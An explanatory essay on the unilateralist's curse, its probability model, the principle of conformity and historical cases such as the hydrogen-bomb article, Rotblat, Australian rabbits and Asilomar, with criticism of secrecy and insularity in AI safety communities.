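# The unilateralist's curse as an argument for seeking group agreement before disclosure

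## The problem of information that any one of several people can release

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for a harmful act to happen too often when any one of several well-meaning people can do it and each acts on their own estimate of its value. Three Oxford researchers, Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, named it in a 2013 working paper and published the finished argument as *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Their examples include bringing rabbits to Australia and cooling the planet with sulphate particles, and several concern the release of information. One piece of advice drawn from the curse is that people who hold dangerous information should get the agreement of the others who hold it before disclosing it. Whether the curse supports that advice is disputed.

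The paper opens with a hypothetical case in which a group of scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally creates an airborne form of the virus. Publishing the discovery could help people develop defences, but it could also help someone build a devastating weapon. Most of the group think publication is too risky. One member disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

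This scientist's opinion alone settled the matter, and it would have done so whether the group had three members or thirty. Nothing in the story suggests he was careless or selfish, and he may even be right, since an early warning might bring a defence sooner.

The discovery is an information hazard, or "infohazard". *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines this as a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. One of its examples is the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea can also be hazardous without the data behind it, because proof that something is possible encourages others to try it. The scientist at the conference could therefore have done damage without reading out a sequence. Asking for advice is awkward for the same reason, since a colleague must hear at least the idea before giving an opinion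 on it. Bostrom did not try to weigh the harms of information against its benefits, and calling a result an information hazard leaves open whether anyone should keep it secret.

The scientists are also in what Bostrom and colleagues call a unilateralist situation, in which each member of a group can carry out or block something regardless of what the others want. In one real case, only four governments, by their count, knew the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s, and each had kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy shut the public out of nuclear policy. Forty years earlier, the physicist Joseph Rotblat had noticed that uranium fission might sustain an explosive chain reaction. He resolved to tell nobody, and other physicists with similar results may have done the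 same. When war broke out, he changed his mind and told colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German nuclear threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether either disclosure was a mistake.

Neither disclosure could be undone. The curse also applies to reversible acts, where people waste effort reversing an act or two camps repeatedly do and undo it, but it is sharper when the act is permanent. The grazier Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, expecting that they "could do little harm", and could not have recalled their descendants if he had changed his mind. Published information cannot be recalled either, whereas a laboratory that keeps quiet this year can still publish next year. This is a limited reason to lean towards delay, because delay can also do permanent harm if the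 disease arrives while the people who could have prepared for it know nothing.

### The winner's curse

The statistical idea behind this problem comes from auctions. Kagel and Levin's *Winner's Curse* recounts how three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, claimed in 1971 that oil companies were earning unexpectedly low returns on the offshore leases they won. The oil under a given tract is worth roughly the same to every company, but nobody knows how much is there, so each company bids based on its own experts' estimate. Even if the estimates are right on average, the winner will tend to be a company whose experts guessed too high, and it will overpay unless it has allowed for this. Thaler's *The Winner's Curse* (1988) quotes the engineers as saying that a company should feel "ill" when it has beaten fifty rivals to a tract.

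Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction But Don't Want the Prize*, measured the effect by having 419 business students at Boston University submit sealed bids for lots such as 800 pennies or paper clips with a fixed cash value. Every lot was worth $8.00, which the students did not know. Their estimates averaged only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, a loss of $2.01. In 22 of the 48 auctions, though, the typical winner paid less than $8.00. The students made no real allowance for the number of rival bidders, although winning against twenty-five rivals is much stronger evidence of a large overestimate than winning against three.

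A careful bidder avoids overbidding by asking, before bidding, what the lot is probably worth if this bid is the highest. The scientist with the airborne virus could similarly ask what he can infer about the value of speaking if everyone else who knows about the virus has chosen to stay silent. He has less excuse than the bidder for not asking, since he presumably knows what his colleagues think, while the bidder can't see anyone else's estimate.

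In the winner's curse, bidders want a profit, while in the unilateralist's curse, people want whatever is best for everyone. Their good motives don't protect them, because the person with the most optimistic estimate is still the one who acts. An oil company that overbids loses its own money and so has reason to bid lower next time, but if the scientist misjudges, most of the harm falls on strangers.

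### A statistical claim, a moral proposal and a social norm

People who invoke the unilateralist's curse may have any of three things in mind, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The statistical claim is that when several people can each release something, and each acts on a private estimate of its value, the most optimistic estimate determines whether it is released. Suppose five scientists could each publish a discovery, and publication would do harm, with a true value of −1. Their estimates are −3, −2, −1, −0.5 and +1.5. The average equals the true value and four of the five judge publication harmful, but the fifth publishes. Adding more scientists makes it more likely that at least one estimate is above zero. This reasoning assumes that errors are independent, meaning that they do not share a common cause. If all five had relied on the same faulty report, they would probably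 go wrong together, and a sixth reader of the report would add little to the danger. The reasoning also assumes naive actors, who act whenever their own estimate is positive without considering what the others' inaction implies.

The moral proposal is that people should act alone less often. Bostrom and colleagues call their version the principle of conformity, which requires enough extra restraint to cancel the curse. No theorem about estimates can establish that people should be more restrained, because that depends on how much restraint they already show. A researcher who fears for her job, or who was brought up to defer to her seniors, may already publish too little. Bostrom and colleagues accept that following their principle would make matters worse in a group that already leans heavily against independent action.

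The social norm, that nobody should disclose until the group agrees, is only one way to carry out the moral proposal. A scientist could instead privately set a higher standard for publishing a discovery, without consulting anyone. The paper also considers a rule under which the tallest person able to act decides for the group. This rule requires no agreement about the discovery, but it removes the group's bias towards action because there is no reason to think that the tallest scientist is also the most optimistic.

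The statistical claim can therefore be true while the social norm is a bad one. A group that suffers from the curse could adopt a rule of unanimous agreement and end up worse off, because its most pessimistic member would now decide instead of its most optimistic. Mathematics and experiments can help test the statistical claim, but the moral proposal depends on whether people in a given field now disclose too much or too little, and the social norm depends on how groups behave when they follow such a rule.

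### Consulting, voting and unanimity

"Seek agreement first" can itself mean several things, and they place very different demands on a person who wants to speak.

In its weakest form, the argument is that people should share their evidence and reasoning with others who know the secret, listen to the replies, and then decide for themselves. For example, after two studies in the early 2000s that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for material that could be misused and to take outside advice on whether to publish them. Such consultation can correct a plain mistake, but it doesn't settle disagreements that remain afterward. Bostrom and colleagues observe that people often still disagree even when everyone has heard all the facts.

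A majority rule requires more of people, who must hold a vote and abide by the result. The decision then depends on the members with moderate views, so one unusually hopeful or fearful member cannot determine it alone.

A consensus rule is the strictest option, because information is released only if everyone consulted agrees, so each person holds a veto. The paper's closest historical example is the moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which splices together genetic material from different organisms. A large group of American microbiologists agreed to the moratorium in mid-1974 while they worked out whether the research was safe, and it held until a conference at Asilomar settled on guidelines in February 1975. The paper describes both the moratorium and the guidelines as developed by consensus, but it also calls the outcome of Asilomar a "broad-based agreement", which falls short of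 giving every microbiologist a veto. The pause also lasted only months. The example is therefore better evidence that scientists can agree to wait than that they should wait until nobody objects.

In the HIV case, four scientists oppose publishing the discovery and one favours it. A majority rule and a consensus rule would both keep it secret, whereas consultation alone would leave the fifth scientist free to go to the conference. If four wanted to publish and one objected, a majority rule would release the discovery and a consensus rule would suppress it. Anyone who defends unanimity has to defend it in this second case, and the usual illustrations of the curse don't help, because they show a lone enthusiast defying a cautious group.

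All of these norms also require a list of who belongs to the group. A laboratory can draw one up quickly, but this is much harder for a loose network of researchers, funders and friends. Many of the argument's readers belong to a network of that kind.

### The communities that took up the argument

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to do as much good as possible with the resources they have. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, Singer (2026), a philosopher who helped launch the movement, describes tens of thousands of people around the world who give to charities backed by strong evidence. Part of the movement turned to threats to human survival, and so to AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing grave harm. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* treats these overlapping groups as a single "AI safety epistemic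 community", with its own web forums, career advice, forecasts and prize competitions.

The unilateralist's curse is a familiar term in the effective altruism community, whose reference work, the EA Wiki, has an entry on it. The entry recommends a group decision procedure, deliberation with others, or a norm of deferring to the rest of the group, but it does not require everyone to agree.

Critics call these communities insular, meaning that the same people fund, train, review and befriend one another and hear little from outside. *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* makes this case in detail in Transformer, a publication whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also one of the field's largest donors. It describes researchers who cluster in the San Francisco Bay Area and London and post their work on community forums, and it warns of a bubble "where groupthink may be mistaken for truth".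 Some insiders agree. In the interviews with AI safety researchers behind *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), "being too insular" was among the most common answers to a question about the movement's mistakes, along with too little independent thought. The criticism has since reached a wider public. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports accusations of alarmism and cult-like behaviour, and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describes attacks on the movement by the Trump administration. In Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, a member of the neighbouring rationalist community grants that its members are often hostile to outsiders but finds the community as a whole "remarkably functional".

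Critics can cite specific examples of secrecy. A former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, recalls in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that researchers were told not to ask even one another what they were working on. The same writer met with discouragement over a blog post estimating when advanced AI would arrive, on the ground that discussing the question openly would make it arrive sooner. This is one person's account, but some insiders have wanted roughly this kind of arrangement. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* describes a hypothetical central organisation that is "open on the inside, closed to the outside". Secrecy at AI companies often has a simpler motive, unrelated to the unilateralist's curse. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal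 staff combed through papers for unflattering implications.

When a group stays silent because of an information hazard, outsiders cannot easily check that reason, because they would have to see the information. They have to trust the group's judgement, which the critics doubt. Close ties within the group also weaken the case for deferring to it. Bostrom and colleagues expect a majority vote to reduce shared bias only if the voters' biases are at least partly independent, and people who read the same forums and depend on the same few funders may well have the same biases.

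## The model of 2013 to 2016 and why the most optimistic estimate decides

The claim that the most optimistic person decides rests on a simple probability model in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, a working paper by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013). The published version keeps the model almost unchanged. In the model, N scientists know the same secret, and any of them could publish it. Publication has a true value V*, which is positive if publishing would do good on balance and negative if it would do harm. Nobody knows V*. Each scientist estimates it with a random error d, and publishes if the estimate, V* + d, is above zero. One publication is enough to release the secret, and further publications have no effect.

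### From one person's error to the group's

Suppose that publishing would do harm, with V* = −1. A scientist will publish only if her error is larger than +1, enough to lift her estimate above zero. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no larger than x. The probability that any one scientist mistakes a harmful publication for a good one is p = 1 − F(−V*). Bostrom and colleagues assume that errors follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so p is 15.9% when V* = −1.

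Each scientist therefore stays silent 84.1% of the time. If their errors are independent, all N stay silent with probability (1 − p)^N, and at least one publishes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. The probability that at least one publishes is 29.2% for two people, 49.9% for four, 57.8% for five and 82.2% for ten. Bostrom and colleagues write that this probability passes 50% with four people, but it reaches 50% only when rounded.

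They also prove that the probability that someone acts approaches certainty as the group grows, unless errors have an upper limit and the harm exceeds it. In that case, no scientist can make a large enough mistake to act, so adding more scientists doesn't increase the risk.

The average loss also depends on how harmful the discovery is. Among five scientists, someone publishes a mildly harmful discovery (V* = −0.5) 84% of the time and a very harmful one (V* = −2) only 11% of the time. Multiplying each probability by the harm gives average losses of 0.42 and 0.22, compared with 0.58 when V* is −1. The group loses most on moderately bad discoveries because nearly everyone recognises the terrible ones and the mild ones do little harm. "Moderate" is relative to the typical error in people's estimates, so even a catastrophe counts as moderate if those errors are large enough.

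When a discovery is worth publishing, having several people who can publish it protects against excessive caution. If V* is +1, a scientist deciding alone wrongly suppresses it 15.9% of the time, while five scientists all suppress it only about once in ten thousand times. Whether the group gains or loses overall therefore depends on how many of its discoveries are harmful.

The economists Sah and Stiglitz had already analysed this trade-off in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), which compares organisations whose members have the same objective but judge projects differently. Their "polyarchy" accepts a project as soon as any one member approves it, and its chance of accepting a bad project is the same 1 − (1 − p)^N. Requiring more approvals keeps out more bad projects but also more good ones, so the best number of approvals depends partly on the quality of the projects on offer,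 and scrutiny is wasteful if almost all of them are good.

In their main example, Bostrom and colleagues assume that V* follows a standard normal distribution, so discoveries are equally likely to be good or bad. One naive actor achieves an average value of 0.28 per discovery, compared with 0.40 for someone who always knows the truth. Two naive actors also average 0.28, because the extra good discoveries released by the second person exactly offset the extra bad ones. The average falls to 0.23 with four people and 0.14 with ten. On this mix of discoveries, the bias towards release begins with the second person but doesn't lower the average value until there is a third.

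### Why unbiased people produce a biased group

The result does not depend on anyone being selfish or biased. A scientist picked at random is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic, and the group's bias comes only from how it combines its members' estimates.

Individual bias is a separate problem from the curse. Shared optimism makes even one person acting alone dangerous, while shared pessimism can offset the curse, but only up to a certain number of people. Suppose each scientist's estimate is one unit too low on average. The chance that at least one of five scientists publishes the harmful discovery (V* = −1) then falls from 58% to 11%, but with fifty scientists it is still 68%.

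One of the best-known arguments for trusting groups rests on much the same arithmetic. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published a theorem about majority votes on questions that have a right answer. The modern form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) assumes that each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. The chance that the majority is right then rises with the number of voters (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

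The scientists meet both conditions when V* is −1, since each is right 84.1% of the time. A majority of the five would be wrong only about 3% of the time, but at least one of them publishes in 58% of cases.

Bostrom and colleagues call the curse the obverse of Condorcet's theorem, and they put the comparison in terms of averages instead of votes. Independent errors tend to cancel when people average their estimates, and they cancel better in a larger group. The largest single error has nothing to cancel it, and a larger group gives it more chances to be extreme. With standard normal errors the two move apart as follows:

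| People | Typical error of the average estimate | Average overestimate by the most optimistic person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 2.51 |

Suppose a hundred scientists each estimate the value of publishing a result, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one unit. The average of their estimates will be almost exact, but the highest estimate will probably be about two and a half units too high. If any of them can publish alone, that highest estimate determines whether the result is published.

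If the group can reverse the act, the chance of a mistake stays the same but the loss shrinks. Suppose five people face an act with V* = −1 and can undo it after a tenth of the harm has occurred. Someone still wrongly acts 57.8% of the time, but the average loss drops from 0.58 to 0.06, plus any loss from undoing the act. This assumes that someone notices the harm in time, and Bostrom and colleagues point out that bad consequences that are not obvious may arrive before anyone sees a reason to reverse course.

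### Correcting for the curse alone

A person who understands the problem can correct for it without speaking to anyone, much as a careful bidder does. The scientist should estimate V* on the assumption that nobody else publishes, because if a colleague publishes anyway, her own decision changes nothing.

In the example with two scientists, V* and the errors both follow a standard normal distribution. Suppose one scientist estimates V* at +0.5. She should first halve this to +0.25, because the errors vary as much as V* does. The result is still positive, so she should publish if she is the only person who knows the secret. But she has an equally careful colleague who would publish at any estimate above 0.54. If he is silent, V* is probably lower than she thought. Taking his silence into account lowers her expected value to about −0.02, so she should keep quiet.

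Bostrom and colleagues turn this reasoning into a rule, which is to publish only if one's estimate exceeds some threshold T. The best threshold for a group of N people is

T_opt(N) = the T that maximises ∫ V P(V) [1 − (1 − F(V − T))^N] dV

V is a possible true value, and P(V) is its probability before anyone looks at the evidence. F(V − T) is the probability that one person's estimate exceeds the threshold when the true value is V, and the expression in square brackets is the probability that at least one of N people's estimates does. The integral is the average value of what the group releases. In the example, the best threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. When a person's estimate is exactly at the best threshold, it favors release just as strongly as the others' decisions not to release count against it.

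A threshold of 1, equal to the typical size of an error, is demanding. With four scientists and V* = −1, it cuts the chance of wrongful publication from 49.9% to 8.8%. In exchange, the group suppresses a good discovery (V* = +1) about 6% of the time, which it almost never did before. Each scientist now misses that discovery half the time, but all four seldom miss it together. Averaged over all discoveries, the four achieve 0.33, compared with 0.23 as naive actors and 0.28 for any one of them deciding alone. With the right amount of caution, then, having more people is an advantage.

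The paper's other formula for this step, which gives the probability of each V* for someone who has the highest estimate, is less helpful. In a group of N equals, each person has a 1/N chance of having the highest estimate whatever V* is, so being the most optimistic carries no information about V* by itself. The most optimistic member should consider how high her estimate is, together with the fact that everyone else's fell short of the standard for acting, and the threshold formula accounts for both.

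To find the threshold, a scientist must know roughly how many others hold the secret, how widely their estimates vary, and how often similar discoveries turn out to be harmful. She must also assume that the others apply the same threshold. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do this, partly because people can seldom express the value of a real decision as a single number to compare. Even without an exact threshold, someone who knows that others could have acted and have not should want a clearly positive estimate before acting, and a higher one the more such people there are.

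### What the result assumes

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N depends on four assumptions:

- The people share a goal, and disagree only about whether the act would serve it.
- Their errors are independent.
- They are naive actors.
- The value of the act does not depend on who performs it.

The threshold calculation drops the third assumption by letting people allow for the curse. Dropping the second has a more drastic effect. Suppose that all five scientists rely on one flawed risk assessment and add no errors of their own. They then have the same estimate, so either all of them want to publish or none does. With V* = −1, the chance of wrongful publication is 15.9%, whether there is one scientist, five or five hundred. A vote would lead to wrongful publication just as often as letting each scientist decide alone.

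Real groups probably fall somewhere in between. If half the variance in each person's error comes from a common source and half is personal, five people wrongly publish about 41% of the time. People can share errors without influencing one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that a secret ballot doesn't guarantee independent errors, because voters who never speak may still have seen the same misleading evidence or learned the same methods. In a footnote to the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues accept that people in real cases are likely to have overlapping information and different starting beliefs, and not to know exactly how many others there are.

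The model also leaves out anyone who could stop the act once it has begun. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks existing institutions often contain the damage. He imagines a researcher whose software identifies a promising malaria drug but also flags possible side effects. Many rivals are running similar searches, so the curse implies that the researcher should hesitate. Armstrong thinks the researcher should almost certainly pass the molecule on anyway, because drug development has many later stages devoted to finding such dangers. Publication has no such stages, so any check has to come before release.

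Armstrong expects the curse to matter most where society has no protection ready, as with small risks of extreme harm, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. He places future artificial intelligence in all three categories. His example of the first is research that gives flu viruses new abilities. Defenders of that research relied on internal review and on reviewers with similar priorities, methods that were developed for ordinary research problems. Extreme risks also leave little data, so people rely on theoretical models and reach very different conclusions. The formula supports his point about disagreement, since doubling the spread of the errors, with V* still at −1, raises one scientist's chance of a mistake from 15.9% to 30.9%, and the chance that at least one of five makes it from 57.8% to 84.2%.

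### The hydrogen bomb, the chain reaction and the rabbits

None of the paper's main historical cases meets all four assumptions. The closest in form is *The Progressive*'s article on the hydrogen bomb, which a magazine's staff decided to publish despite the restraint of four governments. But each government had military reasons for silence, so its silence was weak evidence about whether publication would be good for the world. The staff's disagreement with them was also largely political, and an objection to nuclear secrecy is hard to describe as a random error around some true value. The group included anyone able to piece the mechanism together, not just the four governments and one magazine. Institutions did intervene when an American judge temporarily barred the article in March 1979, but it appeared that November.

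Joseph Rotblat's disclosure, which Bostrom and colleagues added in 2016, involves a better-defined group. Physics World records that Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris and two teams at Columbia University all found the nuclear chain reaction in 1939. It is less clear that Rotblat had the most favourable view of disclosure among them, or that his disclosure changed the outcome. According to the CERN Courier, he confided in a colleague, Wertenstein, in Warsaw in August 1939, before the outbreak of war that supposedly changed his mind, and then made the same case to James Chadwick in Liverpool. His earlier vow of silence may also have been less deliberate than it sounds. The Independent quotes him as writing in 1985 that his first reflex was "to put the whole thing out of my mind". Early in 1940 two other physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, wrote their own reports on a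 uranium bomb. These soon reached the government's scientific advisers, so Britain would probably have started a bomb project without Rotblat.

Many others shared the mistake that Rotblat later recognised. Fear of a German bomb drove the British work, and Physics Today's *The Early Days of Pugwash* calls that fear unfounded, since the Germans had practically abandoned their project as early as 1942. In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalls that Germany was the main motivation for many scientists at Los Alamos, where he worked on the American bomb. A vote among such people at the start of the war would probably have favoured telling the government. If Rotblat's disclosure was an error, it looks more like the case of the five scientists with one flawed risk assessment than that of the lone optimist.

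The rabbits seem to be the cleanest case because the outcome was plainly bad, but many people had brought rabbits to Australia before Thomas Austin did. The University of Cambridge's *DNA profiling solves Australian rabbit plague puzzle* counts at least 90 importations between the first British fleet of 1788 and Austin's shipment in 1859, none of which led to an invasion. Bostrom and colleagues write that many people were in a position to do what Austin did, which wrongly suggests that the others had held back.

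Austin's 24 animals were different because some were wild. Using genetic data from 187 rabbits, Joel Alves and colleagues traced the whole invasion to that one shipment in *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (2022), and they think its wild ancestry was crucial. The value of the act therefore depended on who performed it, or at least on whose rabbits they were, which breaks the fourth assumption. Had Austin asked around, he would have heard of many harmless importations, which would have given him more reason to think that a few rabbits could do little harm. Although the case is good evidence that one person can do permanent damage to a continent, it is poor evidence that the most optimistic of several judges did it.

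A single episode can't show that releases happen too often, because that is a claim about many decisions. Journalism might supply enough decisions to test it. Bostrom and colleagues note that newsrooms regularly have the name of an uncharged murder suspect or a leaked government document, and that the more journalists have it, the more likely one of them is to publish it. But newsrooms also compete for readers, and a race to be first would produce the same pattern even if every editor judged the public interest correctly.

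## The principle of conformity and its authors' doubts

Bostrom and colleagues propose the principle of conformity as a response to the curse. Under this principle, people "acting out of concern for the common good in a unilateralist situation" should reduce their likelihood of "unilaterally undertaking or spoiling the initiative" to a level that, before the outcome is known, "would be expected to lift the curse". A policy lifts the curse if universal adherence to it would remove the surplus or shortage of initiatives that the curse causes.

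The principle restrains lone objectors as well as lone enthusiasts, because it covers spoiling, where one person blocks something that needs everyone's agreement. In the paper's example, from Norse myth, the goddess of the underworld agrees to free the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but one giantess refuses. In 2016 Bostrom and colleagues added the example of vetoes in the United Nations Security Council, some of which may reflect honest disagreement about the common good as well as national interest.

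The word "likelihood" can be taken literally. In a footnote to the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues imagine that each person sees a green light if an act seems worthwhile and a red light if it doesn't, and that the light is right 75% of the time. If good and bad acts are equally common and matter equally, five people who always obey a green light will carry out 76% of the bad acts and nearly all the good ones. They do better if each person acts on a green light at random, a little less than half the time, which cuts the bad acts to 43% and the good ones to 86%. Few people would decide at random whether to publish research on a pathogen, and the paper offers three more practical methods.

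### Pooling information and discounting one's own estimate

The first route is for everyone who could act to share their data and reasoning, in the hope that they will then agree. In 2013 Bostrom and colleagues called fully sharing information ideal when possible. Often people can't do this, because talking takes time and money and they may not know about each other.

Bostrom and colleagues also acknowledge that when the information is secret, telling people about it may itself be the act in dispute. Scientists who already share a secret can discuss it without spreading it further, but a scientist who doesn't know who else has it can find out only by dropping hints, and anyone she consults becomes another person able to release it. In the model, if two naive actors bring in three advisers who are also naive actors, the chance that someone releases a harmful discovery (V* = −1) rises from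 29% to 58%. Consultation can still be worthwhile if the advisers correct a mistake or agree to abide by a joint decision.

The second route is for each person to revise their estimate in light of the disagreement. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that perfectly rational people cannot disagree if they start from the same beliefs and their current estimates are common knowledge. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that this helps much in practice, because real people start from different beliefs and making honest estimates common knowledge can be as hard as sharing data. The threshold that a person can set alone also belongs to this route, and it suits secrets because it requires no conversation.

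### Deferring in action

On the third route, people change what they do but keep their opinions. Bostrom and colleagues sum it up as "comply in action, defy in thought". The scientist who favours publishing the airborne virus may still believe his colleagues are wrong, provided he does not publish it. Bostrom and colleagues do not tie this deference to one moral theory. Someone who thinks that right acts are those allowed by the best set of rules could treat it as a real moral principle, while others could treat it as a guide to doing good under uncertainty.

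Under the simplest norm that Bostrom and colleagues discuss, the tallest person able to act decides for the group. They concede that this gives no protection against that person's mistakes and that hardly anyone would accept it. The norm also needs more information than it seems to, since a scientist can't tell whether she is the tallest without knowing who else holds the secret.

A more realistic norm is to defer to existing laws and customs if everyone doing so would lift the curse. This norm should be easy to adopt because people already accept many such institutions. For example, journals screen papers for possible misuse, and editors did so again after two studies showed how to make bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The norm fails where no suitable institution exists. If every scientist obeys national law, the country with the most favourable view of a technology is the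 most likely to permit it, which recreates the curse among governments. In 2016 Bostrom and colleagues added that existing procedures may be biased.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that where institutions fail, each person able to act should promote a majority vote, abide by the result and encourage others to do the same. People are used to voting, so they might well accept this norm. But the voters must be able to find one another, communicate and trust that the losers will comply.

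Under the last of the proposed norms, people who can't hold a vote imagine one, and each acts only if she judges that most of those able to act would vote in favour. This works perfectly if everyone predicts the others' views accurately. Bostrom and colleagues expect it to help somewhat even if people overestimate how many others agree with them, provided the most optimistic people realise they are unusually optimistic. That is a demanding condition, because an enthusiast who assumes that every sensible colleague shares his view will imagine a vote in his favour and publish, just as a naive actor would.

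Bostrom and colleagues compare several of these strategies for a group of five. On their main assumptions, with good and bad discoveries equally likely and independent errors, the average results are as follows:

| How five people decide | Average value per discovery |
|---|---|
| Each acts on their own estimate | 0.21 |
| The tallest person decides | 0.28 |
| Each applies the best threshold alone | 0.33 |
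| They hold a majority vote | 0.35 |
| They pool their information | 0.36 |
| Someone who always knows the truth decides | 0.40 |

Voting achieves nearly as much as pooling everything the group knows. A threshold does almost as well without any communication, which makes it attractive for secrets if people can estimate it at all. Bostrom and colleagues expect the best norm to combine several of these methods, depending on which institutions exist and how easily people can communicate. They also note that some other voting procedure might be better than a simple majority.

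### Who gets a vote

The proposed votes, real and imagined, include only the people able to act. Bostrom and colleagues raise several objections to this and leave them unresolved. For example, suppose three people could carry out a project and two favour it, while almost all of the millions it would affect think it harmful. It seems wrong for two votes to settle the matter. In 2016, Bostrom and colleagues also suggested that the vote might include everyone competent to judge the project, whether or not they could carry it out.

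A vote among those able to act may also be skewed. A laboratory that thought a line of research too dangerous may never have learned how to do it, so it has no vote, while the laboratories that went ahead do. Bostrom and colleagues also see a case for excluding some people who can act. If five countries could each cool the planet and one intends to do so however the vote goes, it is unclear why the other four should let it vote on what they may do.

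Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg defend the narrow electorate partly by arguing that its members are often easy to identify. This is hard to reconcile with their earlier warning that people in a unilateralist situation may be unable to identify one another. A research team, for example, cannot list every laboratory that might make the same discovery next month.

Widening the vote is particularly hard when the issue is whether to disclose something. In another footnote to the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues return to the airborne virus and point out that outsiders can't judge the discovery without learning what it is, which makes the vote pointless. They suggest that the experts imagine how outsiders who knew the secret would vote on releasing it in the real world, where most people don't know it. This protects the secret, but the experts have to guess the outsiders' votes, and an expert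 who misjudges the danger may well misjudge the public too.

### A majority, and the precedent of Asilomar

None of these norms requires unanimity. Both proposed votes are majority votes, and under the principle a lone objector should hold back just as a lone enthusiast should. A group could choose to decide by consensus, but Bostrom and colleagues never say that one person's objection should be enough to keep a discovery secret. They discuss consensus in connection with the 1975 Asilomar conference, then offer voting as another approach.

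The conference ended with a vote. According to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), the chairman, the biochemist Paul Berg, hoped to reach consensus informally but soon began asking for shows of hands. On the last morning, with the lunch bell already ringing, he put the organisers' provisional statement to the room. Four or five people voted against it. One was James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had called earlier in the week for research to resume without the strict categories that one working group wanted. Another, Stanley Cohen, protested that he couldn't support a text whose wording he hadn't seen.

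*Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, refers to "nearly unanimous acceptance" and records that participants voted by a show of hands. There were 155 participants, 21 of them from the press. Under a true consensus rule, Watson or Cohen could have blocked the statement. The pause in research was voluntary, so it is hard to say whether the work would then have stayed paused or restarted without guidelines. Asilomar is a good precedent for letting a large majority overrule a few objectors, but not for giving each objector a veto.

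The Asilomar conference also shows how much depends on who gets to vote. Berg and colleagues invited mainly people who were doing or planning the research and experts who could help assess its dangers. On the third day the participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group that campaigned for public oversight of science. The signatories, who were bacterial geneticists and molecular biologists, said their profession could not regulate this work wisely on its own and wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. According to Fredrickson, the conference never formally discussed the letter. The participants settled the question among those able to do the research, but many people whom the research might affect did not feel bound by the result. Years of public hearings, local disputes and proposed legislation followed.

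### Galileo, Ellsberg and the two versions of the paper

An obvious objection to the principle is that much progress has come from people who defied their contemporaries. Bostrom and colleagues raised it themselves and handled it differently in 2013 and 2016.

In the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues wrote that the principle could be taken to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun. They called this "embarrassing for our argumentation". In a footnote, they offered a partial reply, saying it is unclear whether many others could have done what Galileo did, or whether everyone involved cared only about the common good.

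The working paper also had a section on powerful groups. A norm that helps people act together helps those who already have power. Bostrom and colleagues gave the example of mafia bosses who run a cartel that any of them could wreck by leaving. Society is better off if the bosses find it hard to cooperate. The problem can arise even when they are sincere, since they may believe that they serve the common good and so think that the principle applies to them.

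Daniel Ellsberg, the American military analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, first appeared in that section. Most people with access to the documents presumably opposed leaking them, while those most likely to favour it, such as the American public and opponents of the war abroad, did not have access. A vote among those with access would therefore have protected the insiders.

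The published version omits Galileo, the mafia bosses and the section on powerful groups. The critical essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes the omission of Galileo. Ellsberg remains, but only as another example of a dissenter who seems to have done good. The journal received the manuscript in November 2014 and accepted it the following June, according to the publication record for Bostrom and colleagues, so the cuts may be due as much to editing as to a change of mind. Still, the published paper lost an important objection, the one about power. The objection from history concerns whether lone dissenters tend to be right, but the one about power holds even if they are often wrong, because it concerns who benefits when a group with something to hide agrees to speak only with its members' approval.

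### The authors' replies

Bostrom and colleagues first reply that the historical record may make dissenters look better than they were, because people remember the successes better than the failures. They suggest that the successes may have been rarer but more extreme. This is plausible, but it doesn't justify the principle, because a few enormous successes can outweigh many small failures. People's memories are also biased in the other direction, since a disclosure that goes wrong leaves a trace, while a useful discovery that a cautious scientist never disclosed does not.

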